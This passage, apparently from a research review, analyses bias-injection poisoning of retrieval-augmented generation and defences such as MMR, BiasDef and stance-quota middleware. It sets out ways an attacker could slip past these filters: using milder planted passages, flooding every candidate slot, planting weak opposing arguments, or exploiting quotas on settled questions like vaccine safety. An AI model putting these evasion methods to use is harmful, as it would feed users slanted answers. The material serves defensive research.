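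The objection is right about the generator but not about the whole system. The attacks in these experiments changed how often the retriever found one side of the facts about birth control or voting machines, but not the facts themselves. Wu and Saxena's planted passages for each side all imitate a single text, so the second to the tenth add almost no evidence. These extra passages influence the answer only because the system treats each one as a separate source.

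When one passage was planted, four ordinary passages usually remained, so these results help to separate reasonable updating from overreaction. The planted passage moved the average PS of the retrieved set by about 0.025 at the low end and 0.033 at the high end. GPT-4.1's answers moved by 0.027 and 0.024, close to what weighting the passages evenly would produce. The DeepSeek model's answers moved by 0.040 and 0.055, more than the average PS of the retrieved set did. This smaller model may have given extra weight to the one passage that argued a case.

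This comparison is rough because the paper defines the shift as an absolute difference. If the researchers applied that definition to each question separately, random variation between answers would also count as a shift. The comparison still suggests that the objection holds better for some models than for others.

A model can also favor one side before it reads any documents. Yang and colleagues point out that if this tendency matches the planted documents, the answer reflects both. Testing the attack in both directions helps separate the two influences. If the documents shift the score equally in each direction, the midpoint between the two scores estimates the model's starting position, and half the distance between them estimates the effect of the documents. The table gives these estimates for the largest dose.

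| Generator | Documents in favour | Documents against | Midpoint | Half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.373 | −0.325 | +0.02 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.370 | −0.424 | −0.03 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.318 | −0.095 | +0.11 | 0.21 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.435 | −0.353 | +0.04 | 0.39 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.495 | −0.314 | +0.09 | 0.40 |

For four of the five models, the estimated effect of the documents is almost the same, between 0.35 and 0.40. Llama's high score of +0.495 therefore probably reflects a starting position slightly in favour rather than greater vulnerability to the attack. The fifth model, Gemma, has the highest midpoint, but the documents moved it only about half as far as the other four. Gemma also had more refused and blocked answers than the other models, up to 18 of 210, but these are too few to explain the whole difference.

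A model's midpoint can be near zero even when it has strong leanings, because leanings in opposite directions cancel out. Models probably also resist planted documents more on subjects they know well, so such documents might move an answer about the invented town's main street further than they moved the answers in either study.

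## Detecting or rebalancing a one-sided set of passages

The slant of an answer depends heavily on the mix of passages the generator receives, so most defences against one-sided poisoning work between the retriever and the generator. They take a longer list of candidates, usually 20, and choose five to pass to the generator. In *Bias Injection Attacks on RAG Databases and Sanitization Defenses*, the first version of the paper on their attack, Wu and Saxena (2025) tested three existing methods of this kind and one of their own. Yang and colleagues later proposed filling a fixed quota of passages for each side.

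### Choosing passages that differ from one another

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which dates from 1998, reduces repetition in search results. It picks passages one at a time, and the next pick is

$$d^*=\arg\max_{d\in R\setminus S}\Big[\lambda\,\text{sim}(d,q)-(1-\lambda)\max_{d_j\in S}\text{sim}(d,d_j)\Big]$$

Here *q* is the question, *R* is the list of candidates and *S* is the set of passages already picked. A candidate's score rises with its similarity to the question and falls with its similarity to the closest passage in *S*. λ balances the two, and both research teams set it to 0.5.

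Suppose MMR has already picked a planted passage about lost takings on the invented town's main street. One remaining candidate is a planted passage about traffic on the parallel street. Its similarity is 0.86 to the question and 0.60 to the first pick, so it scores 0.43 − 0.30 = 0.13. Another is an honest report arguing that takings have begun to recover. Its similarity is 0.80 to the question and 0.75 to the first pick, because both are about takings, so it scores 0.40 − 0.375 = 0.025. MMR therefore picks the second planted passage. Passages that disagree about a figure often use the same words, so MMR can penalize an opposing passage for similarity and pick one from the same side that covers a different topic.

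SMART adds a check for contradictions, in which a language model judges whether each pair of passages conflicts. It combines these judgements with the relevance and similarity scores in a matrix, then looks for a set of passages whose part of the matrix has a large determinant, a number that shrinks as the passages become more alike. For two equally relevant passages with similarity *s* and no conflict, the determinant is proportional to 1 − *s*², which is 0.75 for a similarity of 0.5 and 0.19 for 0.9. Contradiction is also a poor guide to stance, because facts can favour different sides without conflicting, as a fall in takings and a fall in injuries do.

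BRRA varies the question instead of comparing the passages. It adds random noise to the question's embedding several times, retrieves passages for each noisy version, and favours those that appear often and rank highly. Wu and Saxena argue that this achieves little when embeddings have many dimensions, because the noisy versions keep a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the original. That figure is hard to reconcile with their own setting, in which the noise is as long as the embedding. Random noise of that length would be nearly at right angles to the question's embedding, so the cosine similarity between the noisy version and the original would be about 0.71. Their conclusion may still be right, since the noise would also be nearly at right angles to every passage's embedding and would barely change the ranking.

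### What these methods retrieve

The table shows Wu and Saxena's results on their main dataset. "Poison" is the planted passages' average share of the five places, and "relevant pages" is the same figure for relevant Wikipedia pages. The ranges cover attacks towards the two ends of the PS scale.

| Method | Poison, 1 planted | Poison, 5 planted | Relevant pages, no attack | Relevant pages, 5 planted | Shift in answers, 5 planted |
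|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19–0.20 | 0.92–0.93 | 0.64 | 0.06–0.07 | 125–203% |
| MMR | 0.19 | 0.22–0.23 | 0.34 | 0.26–0.27 | 87–118% |
| SMART | 0.18–0.19 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.26–0.27 | 80–105% |
| BRRA | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.05–0.06 | 122–202% |

MMR and SMART gave almost no protection against a single planted passage, because one passage can fill at most 0.20 of the places. When there were five planted passages, they usually let only about one through.

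They also discarded a lot of relevant material. Even without an attack, MMR cut the share of relevant pages from 0.64 to 0.34. A single planted passage moved the answers further with MMR (by 0.048 and 0.067 PS units) than with no defence (0.040 and 0.055), possibly because fewer of the other passages were relevant.

BRRA's results are hard to reconcile. With the defence in place and five passages planted, poison reportedly held 19% of the places and relevant pages about 5%, so irrelevant pages must have held the remaining three quarters. Yet the average PS of the retrieved passages shifted by 272% and 356%, almost exactly as much as with no defence, when poison held more than 90% of the places. Irrelevant pages are unlikely to have produced the same shift.

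The most likely explanation is a scaling error. At the low end of the PS scale, BRRA's poison shares for one, five and ten planted passages are 0.04, 0.19 and 0.20, about one fifth of the undefended shares of 0.19, 0.93 and 0.98. If a script divided BRRA's shares by five one time too many, the true values would be about 0.20, 0.95 and 1.00, which would fit both the shift and the missing relevant pages. Wu and Saxena treat BRRA as the best existing method for keeping poison out, but if its shares are wrong in this way, it was no better than having no defence.

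### How BiasDef chooses a cut

BiasDef, Wu and Saxena's own defence, relies on two things that an effective attacker needs. The planted passages have to be highly relevant to the question, and they have to lean the same way. The most relevant candidates should therefore lean differently from the rest. In the latest version of the paper, BiasDef works as follows:

1. It plots the candidates on a chart, with their relevance to the question on one axis and their PS on the other.
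2. It tries every possible relevance cut and compares the PS values of the passages above it with those below it.
3. It chooses the cut at which the two sets of PS values differ most, and discards everything above it.
4. It gives the generator the five most relevant passages that remain.

To compare the two groups, BiasDef divides the PS scale into ranges and counts the passages in each. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the passages below the cut that fall in range *i*, and *q<sub>i</sub>* is the share of those above it, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

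$$D=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two groups have the same distribution and grows as they differ more. A small constant added to the shares prevents division by zero.

For example, suppose ten candidate passages discuss closing the main street, and there are only two PS ranges, F (for the closure) and A (against it). From most to least relevant, the candidates are A, A, A, F, F, A, F, F, A, F. An attacker planted the first three. The example adds 0.5 to each count to avoid zeros.

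With the cut after the third passage, the group above has three As and no Fs, which become 3.5 and 0.5, or shares of 0.875 and 0.125. The group below has two As and five Fs, which become 2.5 and 5.5, or shares of about 0.31 and 0.69. The divergence is

$$0.3125\ln\frac{0.3125}{0.875}+0.6875\ln\frac{0.6875}{0.125}\approx 0.85$$

No other cut gives a higher value, so BiasDef discards the three planted passages and keeps everything else.

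Now suppose nobody has planted any passages. The seven honest passages move up, three more honest ones are added to the end of the list, and the order becomes F, F, A, F, F, A, F, A, A, F. The table gives the divergence for every cut in both cases.

| Passages above the cut | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three planted | 0.20 | 0.50 | **0.85** | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
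| None planted | 0.09 | **0.29** | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The highest value without an attack is only 0.29, but the rule still cuts there and discards the two most relevant passages, both honest and in favour of the closure. An operator could require a minimum divergence before cutting, which would spare more honest passages but also let weaker attacks through. The right minimum would probably vary by question.

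### What the theorems assume

Wu and Saxena prove that a cut of this kind can separate planted passages from benign ones under certain conditions. In the first version of the paper, every planted passage must be more relevant than every benign one. The planted passages must also either all have a higher PS than every benign passage or all have a lower one. Under these conditions, the divergence has a local maximum at the correct cut, so it is higher there than at neighbouring cuts but could be higher still at a more distant one.

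The main theorem in the latest version has a stronger conclusion, that the correct cut beats all others. It still needs complete separation in relevance, but the PS values of the two groups may overlap as long as their distributions differ. The proof rests on the fact that mixing makes groups more alike. If the cut is too low, benign passages end up above it with the planted ones. When they make up a share *α* of that group, the divergence is at most

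$$(1-\alpha)\,D_{\text{correct}}$$

If the cut is too high, some planted passages end up below it, and the two groups again become more alike.

This works only if the benign passages have the same mix of PS values at every level of relevance, which seems doubtful in practice. An editorial about whether to keep the street closed answers the question more directly than a history of the street does, and it is also more likely to take a side. The largest divergence could then fall between benign editorials and benign background material. The theorem also deals with whole distributions, whereas BiasDef has to estimate them from about 20 passages.

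Wu and Saxena's own attack does not fully meet the first version's conditions. The theorem requires all planted passages to be both more relevant and more extreme than the benign passages, but in their test this was true of 75% of the planted passages at the low end and 78% at the high end.

### How well BiasDef works

In the latest results, planted passages filled an average of 4% to 20% of the retrieved places with BiasDef, depending on how many were planted and the direction of their bias. Without a defence, they filled 19% to 98%. BiasDef removed all the planted passages for more than 70% of the questions.

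The averages hide how badly it fails on the other questions. If 70% of the questions have no poison and the overall average is 0.20, planted passages must fill about two thirds of the places for the remaining 30%. With an average of 0.15, they would fill half. A user who asks one of these questions may get an answer based mainly on the attacker's material. When only one passage was planted, an average of 0.04 means that the passage still got through for about one question in five.

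BiasDef discards fewer good passages than MMR does. Without an attack, it lowered the share of relevant pages from 0.64 to 0.56. In the first version's tests, five planted passages shifted the answers by 28% and 12% of their original PS. The filter added about half a second per question in those tests.

The algorithm changed between versions but the results hardly did, which needs explaining. In the first version, BiasDef takes two further steps after the cut. It puts back passages whose PS is close to that of the passages below the cut, as long as this increases the divergence, and it discards extra passages whose embeddings are close to those of the discarded group. The latest version describes only the single cut. Yet the first version reports poison shares of 0.04 to 0.16, complete removal for about 73% of questions and, without an attack, 0.55 of the places going to relevant pages, all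 close to the latest figures.

The extra steps may have made little difference, or one description may not match the code that produced the results. Someone could settle this by running the released code with and without the extra steps.

BiasDef may also be detecting persuasive writing rather than bias, because the planted passages are persuasive articles and the benign ones are Wikipedia pages. In the first version, BiasDef finds the direction for PS from the candidates themselves, without anchor passages. The direction in which the candidates differ most could therefore separate encyclopaedia pages from persuasive articles, rather than one side of the debate from the other. A corpus that also held honest persuasive articles for both sides would be a better test.

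### An attacker who moderates the bias

Wu and Saxena argue that stronger bias is easier to detect. This follows from the method, since passages with more extreme PS values produce a larger divergence at the correct cut. An attacker can use milder passages to make detection harder, but those passages also shift the answers less.

The first version of the paper gives some evidence about this trade-off. With five passages planted for each question, BiasDef missed 19% or 20% of those that were both more relevant and more extreme than the benign passages. It missed 60% or 67% of the other planted passages.

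If a strongly biased passage gets through 20% of the time and one with half the bias gets through 60% of the time, their expected effects are 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 and 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30. At these rates, the milder passage has the larger expected effect as long as it keeps more than a third of the bias. The calculation is rough because the passages that escaped more often include some less relevant ones, which may not have reached the top five. Still, it suggests that an attacker who knows about BiasDef would do better with a milder anchor than with the most extreme one, which the attacker in the experiment chose.

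An attacker could also defeat BiasDef more crudely, by planting enough passages to fill all 20 of the candidate places it works on. Every passage left after filtering would then be poisoned. Wu and Saxena planted at most ten passages per question.

### Filling a quota for each side

Yang and colleagues do not try to identify planted documents. Their Stance-Balancing Middleware limits how many places each side can take, whoever wrote the documents:

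1. The retriever returns 50 documents, and a classifier labels the first 20 as supporting, opposing or neutral.
2. The middleware takes the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and the highest-ranked neutral one. If a group is short, it continues down the list to the 50th document.
3. If places are still empty, it fills them with the highest-ranked documents left, whatever their stance.
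4. It adds an instruction, called a debiasing prompt, to the generator's prompt.

The debiasing prompt warns that the documents may be unbalanced. It tells the generator to weigh the strongest evidence on both sides and not to accept a conclusion merely because the document supporting it is longer or more forceful. If the question is genuinely contested, the answer should reflect the disagreement.

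The classifier is a version of RoBERTa, a language model with 355 million parameters, which is small enough to run locally. The team trained it on 1,898 documents and tested it only on topics absent from its training data. It labeled 90.5% of the planted documents correctly. Most of its mistakes confused support with opposition, which is the most damaging error here. If one of the two "opposing" documents actually supports the proposal, the generator receives three documents for it and one against.

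Yang and colleagues tested the middleware's prompt and quota separately to find out which produces its effect. The table shows stance scores with Claude Opus 4.8, where 0 means supporting and opposing answers cancel out.

| Planted documents | Planted share | No defence | Prompt only | Quota only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 14.4% | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
| In favour | 18.9% | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
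| Against | 14.4% | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
| Against | 18.9% | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

Most of the reduction in slant came from the quota. On its own, it moved the score closer to 0 by 0.186 to 0.287, compared with 0.019 to 0.130 for the prompt. The prompt helped much more when the planted documents favoured the proposal, perhaps partly because it made answers more cautious about any proposal. A prompt also cannot supply evidence that the retriever left out. Adding only a debiasing prompt will probably leave most of the slant in place.

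The complete middleware reduced the distance from 0 by between 0.106 and 0.350 across four doses of planted documents and both directions. The two reductions at the smallest dose could be due to chance.

The middleware also worked with four other generators, though a small skew remained. When the planted documents were in favour, the scores were between +0.045 and +0.063, and for three of the four models the confidence interval excluded 0. Much of this skew probably comes from the models. Llama 4 Maverick scored +0.058 with documents in favour and +0.043 with documents against, so its remaining skew hardly depended on which side the planted documents took. Half the distance between the two scores, which estimates the effect of the documents, fell from 0.21–0.40 to 0.01–0.05 across the four models.

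The narrower confidence intervals suggest that a score near 0 reflects mostly neutral answers rather than strongly slanted ones that cancel each other out. With documents in favour, Llama's interval shrank from 0.26 wide to 0.10 with the middleware.

### Why fewer planted documents can mean more slant

Yang and colleagues compared the quota with MMR and with choosing five of the 20 candidates at random, all without the debiasing prompt.

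| Method | Planted in favour: documents retrieved | Stance score | Planted against: documents retrieved | Stance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.74 | +0.373 | 1.42 | −0.325 |
| Random choice | 1.27 | +0.330 | 1.15 | −0.234 |
| MMR | 1.05 | +0.197 | 0.90 | −0.148 |
| Quota | 1.18 | +0.153 | 0.99 | +0.038 |

MMR let through fewer planted documents than the quota did, but its answers leaned further when the attack opposed the proposal. The answers also depend on the other documents, and MMR does not ensure that these offset the planted ones, whereas the quota reserves places for the other side. When the attack favoured the proposal, the difference between the two methods was small enough to be due to chance.

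The quota still leaves an attacker some influence. When the attacker argued in favour, planted documents took an average of 1.18 of the two supporting places, more than half of that side's case. An attacker could also plant weak arguments for the opposing side. If these rank above the genuine ones, they would fill the two opposing places and make the attacker's side look stronger. Yang and colleagues did not test this.

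The order of the documents may also matter. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, varied the mix of political viewpoints and of men and women at each position in the retrieved list. The lean of the answers was roughly a weighted sum of the leans at each position, with weights that differed between models. If the weights for five positions were 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, two supporting documents in the first two places and two opposing ones in the last two would give a lean of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, even though each side has two documents.

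Zhao and colleagues' method, FARO, uses the estimated weights to choose relevant documents that should produce balanced answers. It needs a collection already divided into groups, and its underlying linear model made reliable predictions in 17 of 24 settings. The researchers studied ordinary bias in retrieval, so their results do not show how well FARO would work against an attacker.

### Cost, and answers without an attack

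The middleware adds little delay on a graphics card. Classifying 20 documents took 89 milliseconds, about 1.5% of the 5.9 seconds that the generator typically took to answer. On an ordinary processor, classification took almost a second. Searching all 50 documents for a missing side took 0.34 seconds on a graphics card and 3.8 seconds on an ordinary processor.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether the middleware makes answers worse when nobody has planted anything. A language model rated answers on five-point scales without knowing which system had produced them. With the middleware, ratings rose from 4.00 to 4.51 for coverage of the arguments and from 4.72 to 4.88 for relevance, while those for accuracy and support from the sources barely changed. Two people who rated 50 pairs of answers also preferred the middleware's on all four scales. However, all the questions were controversial,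 so covering both sides was usually appropriate.

### When one side has no documents

The middleware can only fill its quota from the documents the retriever finds. Suppose the 50 documents retrieved about the main street include 49 against the closure, one neutral report and none in favour. The middleware takes two documents against the closure and the neutral one, then fills the two remaining places by rank, so the generator receives four documents against the closure and none for it. The debiasing prompt calls for the strongest evidence on both sides, but the main prompt in the experiment restricted the generator to the retrieved documents.

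To remove a side, an attacker would have to push every document on that side below 50th place. For a national controversy, that could take dozens of planted documents per question, compared with the five that were enough to dominate an undefended system in Wu and Saxena's test. For a question about one street in a small town, there may be only two or three documents on that side to displace, or none. When the search finds nothing for one side, the operator could at least tell users, because filling the empty places without a warning hides the problem from them.

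### False balance on settled questions

A quota that gives both sides equal space can mislead people when the evidence overwhelmingly supports one side. Journalists call this false balance. It is a serious objection to using the middleware for every question, because the distortion would occur even without an attacker.

The middleware could also make attacks easier. Suppose that every genuine document in a corpus describes the HPV vaccine as safe, and an attacker plants two that cast doubt on it. Without the middleware, both would have to rank in the top five to reach the generator. With it, they only have to rank in the top 50, because it reserves two of the five places for opposing documents and there are no others in the corpus.

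Yang and colleagues restrict their method to controversial questions on which evidence supports more than one position. Zhao and colleagues aim for equal numbers because their test questions favour neither group, and they state that this is "not a general requirement" for other questions.

These limits answer the objection only if the operator can tell which questions are settled. If the system judges this by looking for disagreement among the retrieved documents, the same planted documents could make a settled question look contested. A list based on sources outside the corpus, such as reviews by medical bodies, would be safer, but someone would have to maintain it and decide the borderline cases. The objection is much weaker for questions about policy or values, such as whether to keep a street closed.

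BiasDef does not impose a balance, so it avoids this problem. On a settled question, the benign passages should lean the same way, and the planted ones should stand out more clearly. But an accurate report of a newly discovered side effect would also stand out, and BiasDef might discard it.

### Checking where documents come from

None of these methods uses provenance, which can differ even when two texts are identical. Provenance records could be used to help identify an attacker and to limit how much any one source contributes. If five planted passages come from the same website, a rule that allows one passage per site would reduce them to one. Applying this rule does not require estimating stance or judging whether the question is settled.

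An attacker could respond by spreading the passages over several websites. This takes more work, but domain names are cheap. The rule would also discard useful material when one organisation is the main authority on a subject, as the town council may be for traffic counts. Provenance checks are weakest on the open web and most promising in private collections, where the operator can require people to sign in and approve documents before they enter the corpus.

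### Showing readers the spread of sources

An assistant could also leave the retrieved documents as they are and show users how they lean. For example, an answer about the main street might include a note that four of the five sources oppose the closure and that three of them come from the same website. This would keep honest one-sided documents and would not require equal numbers of documents for each side of a settled question. It would also give users a reason to doubt an answer that otherwise looks fine.

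The labels would often be wrong. With Yang and colleagues' classifier, at least one of the five selected documents had the wrong label for 23% to 31% of the questions. Users may also ignore the display, or take it as a measure of expert or public opinion. If an attacker has planted most of the documents, a display showing 45 of 50 sources against the closure could make the attack more persuasive. Counting independent publishers instead of documents would reduce this risk, but it would require the same records as a provenance check.
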